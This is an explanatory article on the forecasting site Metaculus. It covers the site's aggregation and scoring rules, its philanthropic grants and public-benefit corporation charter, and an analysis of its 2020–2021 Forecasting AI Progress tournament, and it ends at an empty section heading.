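# Metaculus's AI forecasting and its philanthropic funding

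## How Metaculus collects and scores forecasts

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people estimate the chances of future events, including elections, epidemics and advances in AI, which is one of its main subjects. It combines their estimates into one public forecast per question and scores each participant once the outcome is clear. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched the site in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022.

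Metaculus asks its users for the probability of an event, and they stake no money. In a betting market, by contrast, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus users earn a public track record, leaderboard places and medals; until November 2023 they earned points. Some tournaments add cash prizes, but a forecaster who does badly loses only standing. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in 2023 that large stakes tempt traders to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it, though she was defending her company's product. Without stakes, users can answer an AI question about 2050 without tying up money for decades, but they can also answer it carelessly without losing money.

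### The life of a question

One question in Metaculus's 2025 contest with Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, was whether a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

Any registered user may propose a question like this. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, especially the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the outcome. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract in its FAQ. For the AGI question, they have to specify which labs count as major, whether an executive's remark in an interview counts as a claim by the lab, and how to treat a lab that announces AGI under its own definition. A question page usually includes background material too, but only the criteria determine how the question resolves.

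Users can enter a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% from a question's open date and change it until the close date. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first, because the first few answers might anchor the rest. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's life, or about five weeks on a one-year question, unless the user renews it. Staff try not to change a question's criteria while it is open, since a change of meaning can hurt people who answered the earlier version.

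Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question. The AGI question resolves Yes if a lab makes a qualifying claim and No if the year ends without one. If reports conflict about what a lab's chief executive told the staff, and nobody can establish the facts, the administrators resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, the administrators annul the question. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Before April 2023, the label Ambiguous covered both. Metaculus also annuls questions that have no workable way to resolve No, because forecasters who noticed this would learn to lean towards Yes. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can name a person or panel in advance, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome.

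These rules are fair to forecasters, but they limit the track record to questions whose wording held up. Wording is likely to fail fairly often in questions about AI, because the field's vocabulary is unsettled and its benchmarks go out of date quickly.

The AGI question is binary, so it resolves Yes or No and a forecast is a single probability. The answer to a continuous question is a number or a date, such as the date someone will announce the first general AI system. To forecast it, the forecaster combines up to five adjustable curves into a probability distribution over a range. The range's bounds may be closed, so that all the probability falls inside it, or open, so that the forecaster can put some probability outside it.

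### Combining the forecasts

The main public aggregate is the Community Prediction. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and gives each a weight proportional to

e^√n

On a binary question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median of the forecasts, which is the probability with half of these weights' total on each side. On a continuous question, Metaculus uses the same weights to combine the users' distributions into one.

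If 100 people have answered, the newest forecast weighs about 8,000 times as much as the oldest, and the newest 13 together hold just over half of the weight. Thirteen people who update to the same figure can therefore move the median to that figure, while two or three eccentric answers hardly shift it. The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts, not on their age, so a year-old forecast keeps its full weight if nobody has answered since. This can leave a neglected question with an outdated aggregate. Metaculus excludes bots (programs that forecast with an AI model) from the calculation by default.

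In 2017 Metaculus added a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. It used an internal reputation score that started at −0.5 for newcomers and then averaged each person's performance relative to others on resolved questions. The algorithm also extremised the result, pushing the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The reasoning is that a crowd whose members hold different information tends to be too cautious on average. Extremising makes the forecast worse when the crowd is not too cautious.

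In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee tested how much the weighting improved accuracy on resolved binary questions, about a thousand of which had at least 50 forecasters. A Community Prediction rebuilt from only the best 5 to 30 forecasters never clearly beat the ordinary one, and on questions with 100 or more forecasters it did worse on average. The Metaculus Prediction was mostly more accurate than both, but the margin could be tiny. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average error (a Brier score, defined below) of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the simple median. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows readers the Community Prediction, though the retired prediction's past values remain visible in a tool on the site.

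### Four scoring rules

The simplest score for a binary forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the probability and o is the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

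The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is slightly worse.

Metaculus builds its own scores on another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

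log score = ln P(outcome)

It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Log if Yes | Log if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

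The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of 99.9% only slightly more than a wrong forecast of 99%, while the log score penalizes it 50% more. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters a great deal.

Continuous questions need a different measure, since the chance of hitting any exact number is zero. The counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let the question's range run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an answer at or below x. Then

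CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

where o is the outcome and the term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome lies at or below x and 0 if it does not. The formula amounts to asking, at every point in the range, "will the answer be at or below here?", taking the Brier score of each reply, and averaging. Lower is again better.

Suppose a question asks how many billions of dollars a company will spend on AI chips next year, with a range of 0 to 100. A forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 40 and 70, and the answer turns out to be 60. The two parts of the integral, below and above the outcome, come to 0.030 and 0.004, for a CRPS of 0.033. The usual baseline, a uniform distribution that treats every value in the range as equally likely, scores (0.6³ + 0.4³)/3 = 0.093, so the forecaster did much better. If the answer had been 90, the forecaster would have scored 0.30, worse than the baseline's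 0.24, because the forecast was narrow and in the wrong place.

The log score also has a continuous version, which uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. In the chip example, that height is 3.33 on the rescaled range, which gives a log score of about 1.2, compared with 0 for the uniform baseline. If the answer falls outside the forecaster's range of 40 to 70, the height is zero and the score would be minus infinity, but Metaculus adds a floor of 0.01 to every curve, so the score is about −4.6 instead. The log score is the same whether the answer is 71 or 90, while the CRPS at 71 is only 0.11 because it gives credit for being close. *Scoring Rules* calls the log score local and the CRPS global. Metaculus staff find the theory behind local rules more appealing but think these rules probably add noise in practice.

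The fourth measure compares forecasters with one another. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average gap between one person's log score and those of the N other forecasters on the same question, multiplied by 100:

peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the person gave to the actual outcome, and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th other forecaster gave it. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20% and the event happens, their peer scores are about +84, +41 and −124. Participants' scores on each question sum to zero. Since March 2024, a tournament entrant's rank has depended on the sum of their peer scores, and their share of the prize on the square of that sum. For its contests between bots and Pro Forecasters (people it pays because of their strong records), Metaculus uses a version that compares only two sides, called the head-to-head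 score.

Metaculus averages all its own scores over the whole time that a question is open, and the hours before a user's first forecast count as zero. The hours between an early resolution and the scheduled close also count as zero. Without this second rule, people could game any question of the form "will X happen before the deadline?". Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, so a forecaster could say 99% at the start and drop to a low figure later. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. In this example, the rule raises the average score for honest forecasts from +36 to +56 and lowers the average for the trick from +68 to +48.

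### Comparing one score with another

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If three in ten AI questions resolve Yes, someone who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve Yes. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it also depends heavily on which questions are asked.

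Even a forecaster who knows that an event's chance is exactly q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A score of 0.20 could therefore be very good on one set of questions and poor on another. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that a forecaster who wants to keep an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly. Those are often the questions on which decision-makers most want help.

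Comparing forecasts with a baseline can also mislead. Always answering 50% is easy to beat on questions about dramatic events, because most of them do not happen. On continuous questions, the strength of the uniform baseline depends on the range the question writer chose. If the range in the chip example is stretched to 200 billion dollars while the forecast and the outcome stay the same, the forecaster's CRPS falls from 0.033 to 0.017 and the baseline's rises from 0.093 to 0.123. The forecaster then looks more than seven times as good as the baseline instead of about three times.

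It is better to compare forecasts of the same events, because differences in question difficulty then cannot explain a gap in scores. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, written by a Metaculus employee, compares forecasts on 64 binary questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. However, the questions were not selected at random, and Metaculus had many more forecasters per question.

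Peer scores apply the same idea to individuals, but they depend on who else is forecasting. An average score among experts may take more skill than a high score among beginners. Forecasters can also do well by copying the community median, because it beats most of the individuals behind it. Copying worked under the old points system too. Sempere and Lawsen wrote that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the median. Copying also makes the aggregate slower to react to news, because people who copy seldom come back to update. To counter this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a substantial early period on many tournament questions, according to its current *Scores FAQ*. It can also score only the forecasts that stand when the prediction is revealed.

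These rules do little for questions that resolve decades from now, including some of the best-known AI questions. Some Metaculus questions run to 2050, 2100 or beyond. A forecaster who spends a weekend on one of them gets no score, feedback or leaderboard place until it resolves, while a forecaster who spends it on questions about next month gets results next month. Early resolution only partly helps, because the time between resolution and the scheduled close scores zero. If a question open from 2020 to 2100 resolves Yes in 2030, a forecaster who held 80% throughout gets only an eighth of the score that the same forecast would earn on a question that ran its full course. The default lapse after a tenth of a question's life is also too slow to help much, since an untouched forecast on an 80-year question stands for eight years.

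The scoring rule is still proper on such questions, so nobody gains by misreporting a belief, but it gives forecasters very little reason to form one carefully. Any care they take has to come from other motives, such as interest in the subject or the respect of other forecasters, which Dempsey considered the site's real draw anyway.

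## The grants and the change to a public-benefit corporation

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists five awards to Metaculus between 2019 and 2024, totaling about $11.9 million. The largest was $5.5 million in 2022.

| Date | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 (contract) | Work on forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the forecasting platform and Metaculus's services |
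| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |
| May 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing the forecasting abilities of language models and people |

Of this, $632,400 (about 5%) was specifically for forecasts about AI or by AI. The other $11.25 million was for the platform as a whole, which also hosts questions on wars, epidemics, elections and space travel.

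### Money for AI and money for the platform

The 2019 award was a contract for work, and it led to the Forecasting AI Progress tournament. Carl Shulman recommended it as an external investigator, Open Philanthropy's term for someone outside its full-time staff whose proposals go through the usual internal discussion. Open Philanthropy bars external investigators from recommending organizations they are affiliated with. According to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, it also paid Hypermind, another forecasting company, under a separate contract of $121,124 to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development.

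The $532,400 grant supported contests between bots and human forecasters. It came through what Open Philanthropy describes as an open call for projects that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. It originally described the 2019 contract as part of the same area, but its database lists that contract under forecasting, so adding up the awards by focus area understates the AI money by $100,000.

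The three platform grants were also related to AI. Open Philanthropy said the 2022 grant would give itself, its grantees and many others better tools for planning, and it cited extreme risks from AI and from synthetic pathogens as examples. For the 2023 grant, it again said it wanted more accurate forecasts about AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* repeats this reasoning and adds that Metaculus has a strong track record and sells forecasting services directly to organizations. None of the three grant descriptions specifies a share for AI.

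The people who handled the grants were also mainly concerned with AI. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team was responsible for forecasting grants until forecasting became a separate focus area with two full-time employees, a change Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*. The $11.25 million is therefore best read as general support from a funder that cared more about AI than about most of Metaculus's other subjects. It is unknown how much of it paid for work on AI questions.

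Open Philanthropy mostly advised on money that belonged to others, so it described these grants as "recommended". Its main backer was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* give the same sums and dates for those two grants.

### Since 2024

A copy of the funder's list from November 2025 shows no award to Metaculus after May 2024. The funder continued to support other forecasting work. In February 2025 it recommended $10.08 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and collects forecasts from experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*.

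Payments to Metaculus may have continued despite the gap. The April 2024 grant may have covered several years, and the funder could also have bought services through contracts, for which it says it usually publishes no page. But the list gives little support to the claim that Metaculus continues to receive millions of dollars a year, made in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a widely discussed essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold.

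In early 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed the separate forecasting program it had launched two years earlier. It had invited proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, and planned to spend $8–10 million on them. Its *Request for Proposals* records that on February 25, nineteen days after applications closed, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

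### What the new charter required

Metaculus announced on September 12, 2022, that it had become a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to stated public benefits. Such a company can pay dividends to shareholders, and gifts to it don't qualify for the tax deduction for charitable donations.

The rules vary by US state. In Delaware, which has the best-known version, a company must write at least one specific public benefit into its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must send its shareholders a progress statement at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter says so. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing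 to balance these interests. Under rules like these, a forecaster or grantmaker who thinks the company has neglected its public purpose has no right to sue.

Metaculus wrote three commitments into its charter:

- to foster the growth, learning and development of the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers;
- to support "stakeholders who are serving the public good" by informing their decisions;
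- to give the public more access to information about forecasts of public interest.

These are broad enough that almost any free tournament on a serious subject would advance at least one of them. They set no specific targets, and they don't cover how the company chooses its questions or how much of its money may come from one source.

Metaculus promised to report on its commitments every year, which is more than Delaware requires, but it is unclear whether it did so. Dempsey published a detailed letter about 2022 that covered much of what such a report would, including tournaments, research papers and work for public health agencies. She mentioned the new charter as one of the year's events, but did not present the letter as the report the charter called for. In February 2025 the company posted a general update called *The State of Metaculus*. None of the 30 posts listed in its news section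 from that month to October 2025 mentions the charter or its commitments in the title.

### Did the grant lead to the conversion?

In the spring of 2022, Metaculus broadened its mission to building "epistemic infrastructure", meaning shared tools for understanding and predicting the world's most important problems. Open Philanthropy dates its $5.5 million award to May, and Metaculus announced it on July 28 in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. In September, Metaculus announced its change to a public-benefit corporation and, in the same post, introduced a team dedicated to AI forecasting.

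Dempsey wrote in her letter that the charter change came "shortly after" the grant, but neither side has described the conversion as a condition of the money. Metaculus said it wanted its structure to reflect the nature of its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics. The funder made the award about four months before Metaculus announced the change, so Metaculus did not have to be a public-benefit corporation to get the grant. The two sides could still have discussed a conversion beforehand.

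The link between the grant and the AI team is somewhat stronger. Dempsey wrote that the company had a mandate to expand its platform, programs and operations, and that it doubled its headcount over the year. It built teams for leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design, and rewrote nearly all of its software. The 13 tournaments it launched that year offered only $77,500 in prizes in total. Dempsey did not say which salaries the grant covered, but the company seems unlikely to have grown this fast without it, because it had little other known income.

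### The AI team and a new chief executive

Lawrence Phillips, who had been a senior machine learning engineer at Metaculus, led the AI team. In September 2022 the company was hiring a quantitative research analyst, an AI forecasting research analyst and a machine learning engineer for the team. Phillips also planned to publish a detailed roadmap.

Metaculus's AI work continued, but there is little public trace of the team as a unit. EA Forum's *Metaculus* lists posts about a tournament on Chinese AI chips in December 2023, a series on the future of AI in March 2024 and the first bot contest that July. In February 2026 Metaculus gathered its tests of AI forecasters under the name FutureEval. Phillips is not an author on any of the 20 posts from October 2024 to May 2026 that Metaculus lists there. The 2022 plan was to forecast how AI would develop, whereas FutureEval mainly measures how well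 AI systems can forecast other things.

The leadership changed in the meantime. Before becoming chief executive, Dempsey had advised Metaculus for more than a year and led its pandemic project. When Metaculus announced her appointment, its founders said they would stay closely involved, and one remained board president. Deger Turan succeeded her in 2024. According to *Vehbi Deger Turan*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, he came from the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed a tool that helps government officials hear from under-resourced communities. Before that he founded a company that forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers.

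Turan's first major decision was to make the software open source, so that outsiders could read, copy and improve it. Turan (2024) announced the plan in June, and Metaculus carried it out in October. This gives the platform some protection against losing a funder, because others could run the code if the company closed. They would still need to attract forecasters and pay people to write and resolve questions, and that work accounts for much of the cost.

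Turan kept to Dempsey's account of the company's purpose. In an April 2026 podcast from Lawfare (2026), a publication on law and national security, he still described forecasting as epistemic infrastructure. The footer of Metaculus's website still called the company a public-benefit corporation in autumn 2026.

### Other sources of income

By August 2022, Metaculus had received over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum, compared with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Both funders are tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy has long been the movement's largest funder.

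The company also sells services. In 2022 it built private forecasting spaces, where an organization can collect forecasts confidentially from its own staff or a chosen group. Metaculus now advertises these alongside custom tournaments and access to its Pro Forecasters. It seems to have put more effort into selling services in 2025, when it sought a head of consulting services in September and more consulting staff in October. This search began more than a year after its last listed grant, although no source connects the two.

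Metaculus's partners have included the hedge fund Bridgewater, the charity evaluator GiveWell, the research organization RAND and the Federation of American Scientists. The prizes in contests with these partners, such as the $25,000 that Metaculus and Bridgewater offered in early 2025, go to forecasters, so they don't show what Metaculus earns. The fees that partners pay Metaculus to run contests are private, and some partners may pay nothing. Metaculus's dependence on its largest funder is clear for 2022 to 2024 but uncertain after that, because without published accounts outsiders can't tell what share of its budget comes from services.

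### How one funder could affect the questions

Open Philanthropy chose the subjects of the 2019 contract and the May 2024 tournaments it paid for, but it let Metaculus choose the subjects under the three platform grants. Those grants came about a year apart, and Metaculus knew which subjects the funder cared about, so it had a reason to favor those subjects even if nobody asked it to.

Metaculus's publications fit this only in part. The four focus areas it named in September 2022 were AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. Open Philanthropy had mentioned AI and pathogens when it explained its grant four months earlier, but climate change was not one of Open Philanthropy's own focus areas. Of Metaculus's 30 news posts from February to October 2025, 11 were about AI or forecasting bots, judging by their titles. Others covered the stock market, the US budget, science funding and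 threats to American democracy. Metaculus would probably have given AI a lot of attention even without the funding. One of its founders was already working on AI risk when the site opened in 2015, four years before Open Philanthropy's first payment, and by 2025 AI was a leading news subject.

A conflict of interest could also arise when Metaculus's administrators resolve questions, because some questions have concerned effective altruism, the movement that the funder supports. The EA Forum lists a 2020 post on forecasts about effective altruist organizations and a 2021 analysis of forecasts about the movement's future resources. The published resolution criteria reduce this risk somewhat, but less when a case is unclear and the administrators have to use judgment.

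Dependence on customers would also distort the choice of questions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors need not pay for platforms because the market will, and cites the billions of dollars that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have raised. But it also complains that these markets mostly produce odds on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes. This weakens the case for leaving platforms to the market, at least for anyone who wants forecasts on AI policy or pandemics. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly replied that prediction markets give people poor incentives to forecast distant or very unlikely events. The institute depends on the same kind of grants, so its chief executive is not neutral, but the point about incentives still holds.

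A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice to organizations, made a more moderate proposal. This commenter thought that philanthropists had spent too much on platforms and research, but still favored giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain core platforms like Metaculus as a public good. The smallest of the three platform grants was $2.75 million. The smaller sum might keep a finished website running and would leave Metaculus less exposed to one donor's priorities, but it would not have paid for its growth in 2022.

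Finding several donors to share the cost would be difficult. In a discussion of the post *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a representative of QURI, a small group that builds forecasting tools, said that most funders connected with effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. Two funders, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had taken an interest in this kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly.

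Metaculus and its funder announced the grants and the new charter without saying how they would affect which questions are asked. Turan came closest in 2024, when he promised that suggestions from users would determine much of what Metaculus builds, but he was mainly talking about software. On the funder's side, Tereick wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted forecasts that could plausibly influence important decisions. That is a reasonable aim for a donor, but it implies a preference for some questions over others.

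The end of the Forecasting Fund probably pushes Metaculus further towards AI. While the fund existed, Metaculus could ask for money to improve forecasting in general. If it now applies to a fund for managing the effects of advanced AI, it will presumably have to compete with other AI projects on that fund's criteria. One commenter on the 2026 essay expected this of forecasting grants generally. Metaculus may also be at a disadvantage because a public-benefit corporation is a for-profit company. In its last call for forecasting proposals, Coefficient Giving said that it preferred nonprofits and would hold for-profit applicants to a higher standard.

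## The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy signed its contract with Metaculus in July 2019, well over a year before the public tournament opened. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a smaller series of AI questions on a separate subdomain rather than its main site. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered them.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an analysis for Open Philanthropy, scored the 34 questions from this series that had resolved. The 11 continuous questions had an average log score of 1.766, where a uniform guess earns 0. The 23 binary questions averaged 0.246. Prieto found no bias towards faster or slower progress in either group, though there were too few questions to check individual subjects.

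The binary questions gave weak evidence that the forecasts were underconfident. Prieto estimated that the forecasts would have fit the outcomes best if their log odds had been roughly doubled, which would turn a forecast of 70% into one of about 85%. However, the 95% interval just included the value for good calibration, so 23 questions are too few to show whether the forecasts were underconfident.

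### Three rounds and $50,000

The public tournament opened in December 2020. Metaculus said in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that it wanted to generate a "massive dataset" of AI forecasts, train models to combine them as well as possible, and use the results to map the future of AI. The tournament's six advisers included Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index. Metaculus co-founder Max Wainwright, who was working at OpenAI by then, also served on the board.

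Metaculus named the three rounds after techniques from statistics and machine learning:

| Round | Forecasting period | Questions | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | December 2020 to February 2021 | 29 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | January to March 2021 | 29 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | February to April 2021 | 30 | $7,500 |

The first two rounds mixed questions about the next six months with questions that ran for more than two years. Questions in the Deep Learning Round ran from two years to more than six. Another $20,000, the Bayes Prize, went to the five best forecasters across all three rounds, and the remaining $6,500 went to an essay contest. The question counts in the table, from Metaculus' *Contests*, add up to 88, while Prieto counted 111. Several pages asked for the same quantity on different dates, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

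Metaculus said in its FAQ that forecasters had to answer every question in a round, "even the hard ones", to qualify for its prizes. It also said that questions running past about mid-February 2022 would not count towards forecasters' performance, because it meant to pay the prizes by 2022, and added that these might be the most important questions. Applied literally, this rule would have left the Deep Learning Round with no questions to score. But the round's leaderboard shows points, and the tournament's official end date is May 1, 2023, so Metaculus probably waited for the questions that came due in February 2023. Even so, a forecaster who read the FAQ in early 2021 had no financial reason to think hard about 2023 or 2030.

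Hypermind, the other forecasting company that Open Philanthropy hired for the tournament, ran the questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy said this work had four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) records another contract with the company, for $147,180, to support forecasts on AI development, but does not link it to the tournament. Comparing the two sets of forecasts could have shown whether both crowds made the same mistakes, but Prieto's analysis covered only the Metaculus forecasts.

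### What the forecasters had to predict

Most of the benchmark questions were about the best published result on a standard test by a given date. For example, 71 people forecast on Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020) between mid-December and mid-February. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The Community Prediction was 90.5 and the result was 90.4. Other benchmark questions covered image classification, object detection, translating plain language into database queries, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

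The questions on computing power covered supercomputers, the price of graphics chips and the size of the largest AI training run. Metaculus measured training runs in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. On the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the community's median forecast for January 2022 was about 17,000, and the result was 13,500.

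Forecasters also predicted how many papers on a given subject would appear on the preprint server arXiv. One question concerned few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from only a few examples. The median forecast for the six months to June 2021 was 746 papers, and researchers posted 744. The economic questions used indicators such as Alphabet's market value and the share of the S&P 500 made up of information technology and communications companies. The forecast for that share in June 2021 was 39.2%, which matched the result.

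Forecasts this close were common on questions that resolved within a few months. They are weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, because many of these quantities change little in that time.

### How Prieto tested for bias

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that favored forecasters with better records, as it stood when each question closed, and calculated how much probability it had placed at or below the true answer. If that probability was 97%, the result fell at the forecast's 97th percentile.

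For an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Forecasts that are too low push the percentiles up, and vice versa. Prieto reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress, as with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. A high percentile therefore always means AI progressed faster than forecast.

Across all 69 questions, the percentiles did not differ detectably from an even spread under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test. But the results varied by category. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and paper counts. They had also been somewhat too optimistic on the economic questions, though chance could easily explain that error.

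The forecasts and results behind the analysis give the following breakdown. A well-calibrated forecaster would see about a quarter of results beyond each quartile.

| Category | Resolved | Average percentile of result | Faster than upper quartile | Slower than lower quartile | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 15 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 0 | 4 | −0.60 |
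| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 1.21 |

The pooled test found no bias because errors in opposite directions offset each other. This makes it a poor guide to whether Metaculus was too bullish or too bearish about AI, since its result depends on how many questions of each kind the tournament included.

The evidence on benchmarks is weaker than the count of 15 out of 32 suggests. The 95% interval for the average percentile is about 52 to 74, which barely excludes the unbiased value of 50. The interval was also calculated as if the 32 questions were independent, but they covered only 13 measures, most of them on two or three dates. A single strong paper on object detection could push several results above their forecasts. Asked in the comments how much to trust the finding, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark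 progress up to then, which seems about right.

A benchmark record can't normally fall, so a forecaster who expects no change and puts nearly all the probability next to the current record can only underestimate progress. Some of the apparent pessimism may therefore have been overconfidence. On many of these questions, the forecast was only slightly off, but its range was very narrow. For the June 2021 question on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the median forecast was 90.74, and the result of 90.94 was at the 88th percentile of the forecast.

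### The accuracy scores

The average log score at question close was 0.701. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, and the small series of 2019–2020 had reached 1.766. Prieto explained in a comment that, with a base-2 logarithm, the score counts bits of information beyond a uniform guess. On that reading, the tournament forecasts typically put 1.6 times as much probability density on the true answer as a uniform guess would, compared with 4.5 times for the site as a whole. (With natural logarithms, the factors would be 2.0 and 8.8.)

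About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform guess. Prieto concluded that Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, replied that counting how often forecasts beat a uniform guess can mislead. In his example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will still do worse than a uniform guess a third of the time, because totals such as 2 and 12 come up less often than one time in eleven. A rate of 70% is therefore compatible with good forecasting. The average score is harder to explain this way, because in the long run a perfect forecaster can't average less than a uniform guess and will usually average much more.

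That average depends heavily on a few questions. Without two very bad forecasts on graphics chips, it rises from 0.70 to 0.93. The benchmark average depends on four scores above 5. Two came from questions due in June 2021, where forecasters had concentrated their probability in a very narrow range next to the eventual result. The other two came from Montezuma's Revenge, where the result was the lower bound of the question's range and the forecast had concentrated probability there. Prieto called the resulting average "slightly fake". The other 28 benchmark questions averaged 0.04, about the score of a uniform guess.

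Mühlbacher also objected to the comparison with the rest of the site. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus, so forecasters had to make their final predictions further in advance. He suggested using scores averaged over the whole time a question was open, though he expected broadly similar results. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat and had not checked how long after closing other questions on the site typically resolved.

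Wide ranges inflate scores here too, since doubling a question's range adds one point to the base-2 log score of an unchanged forecast. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 would disappear if ranges elsewhere on the site were about 2.8 times as wide as the tournament's, relative to the real uncertainty. Nobody has published a comparison of the ranges, so the gap is weak evidence that the tournament's forecasters did worse than Metaculus users usually do.

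### Time and crowd size

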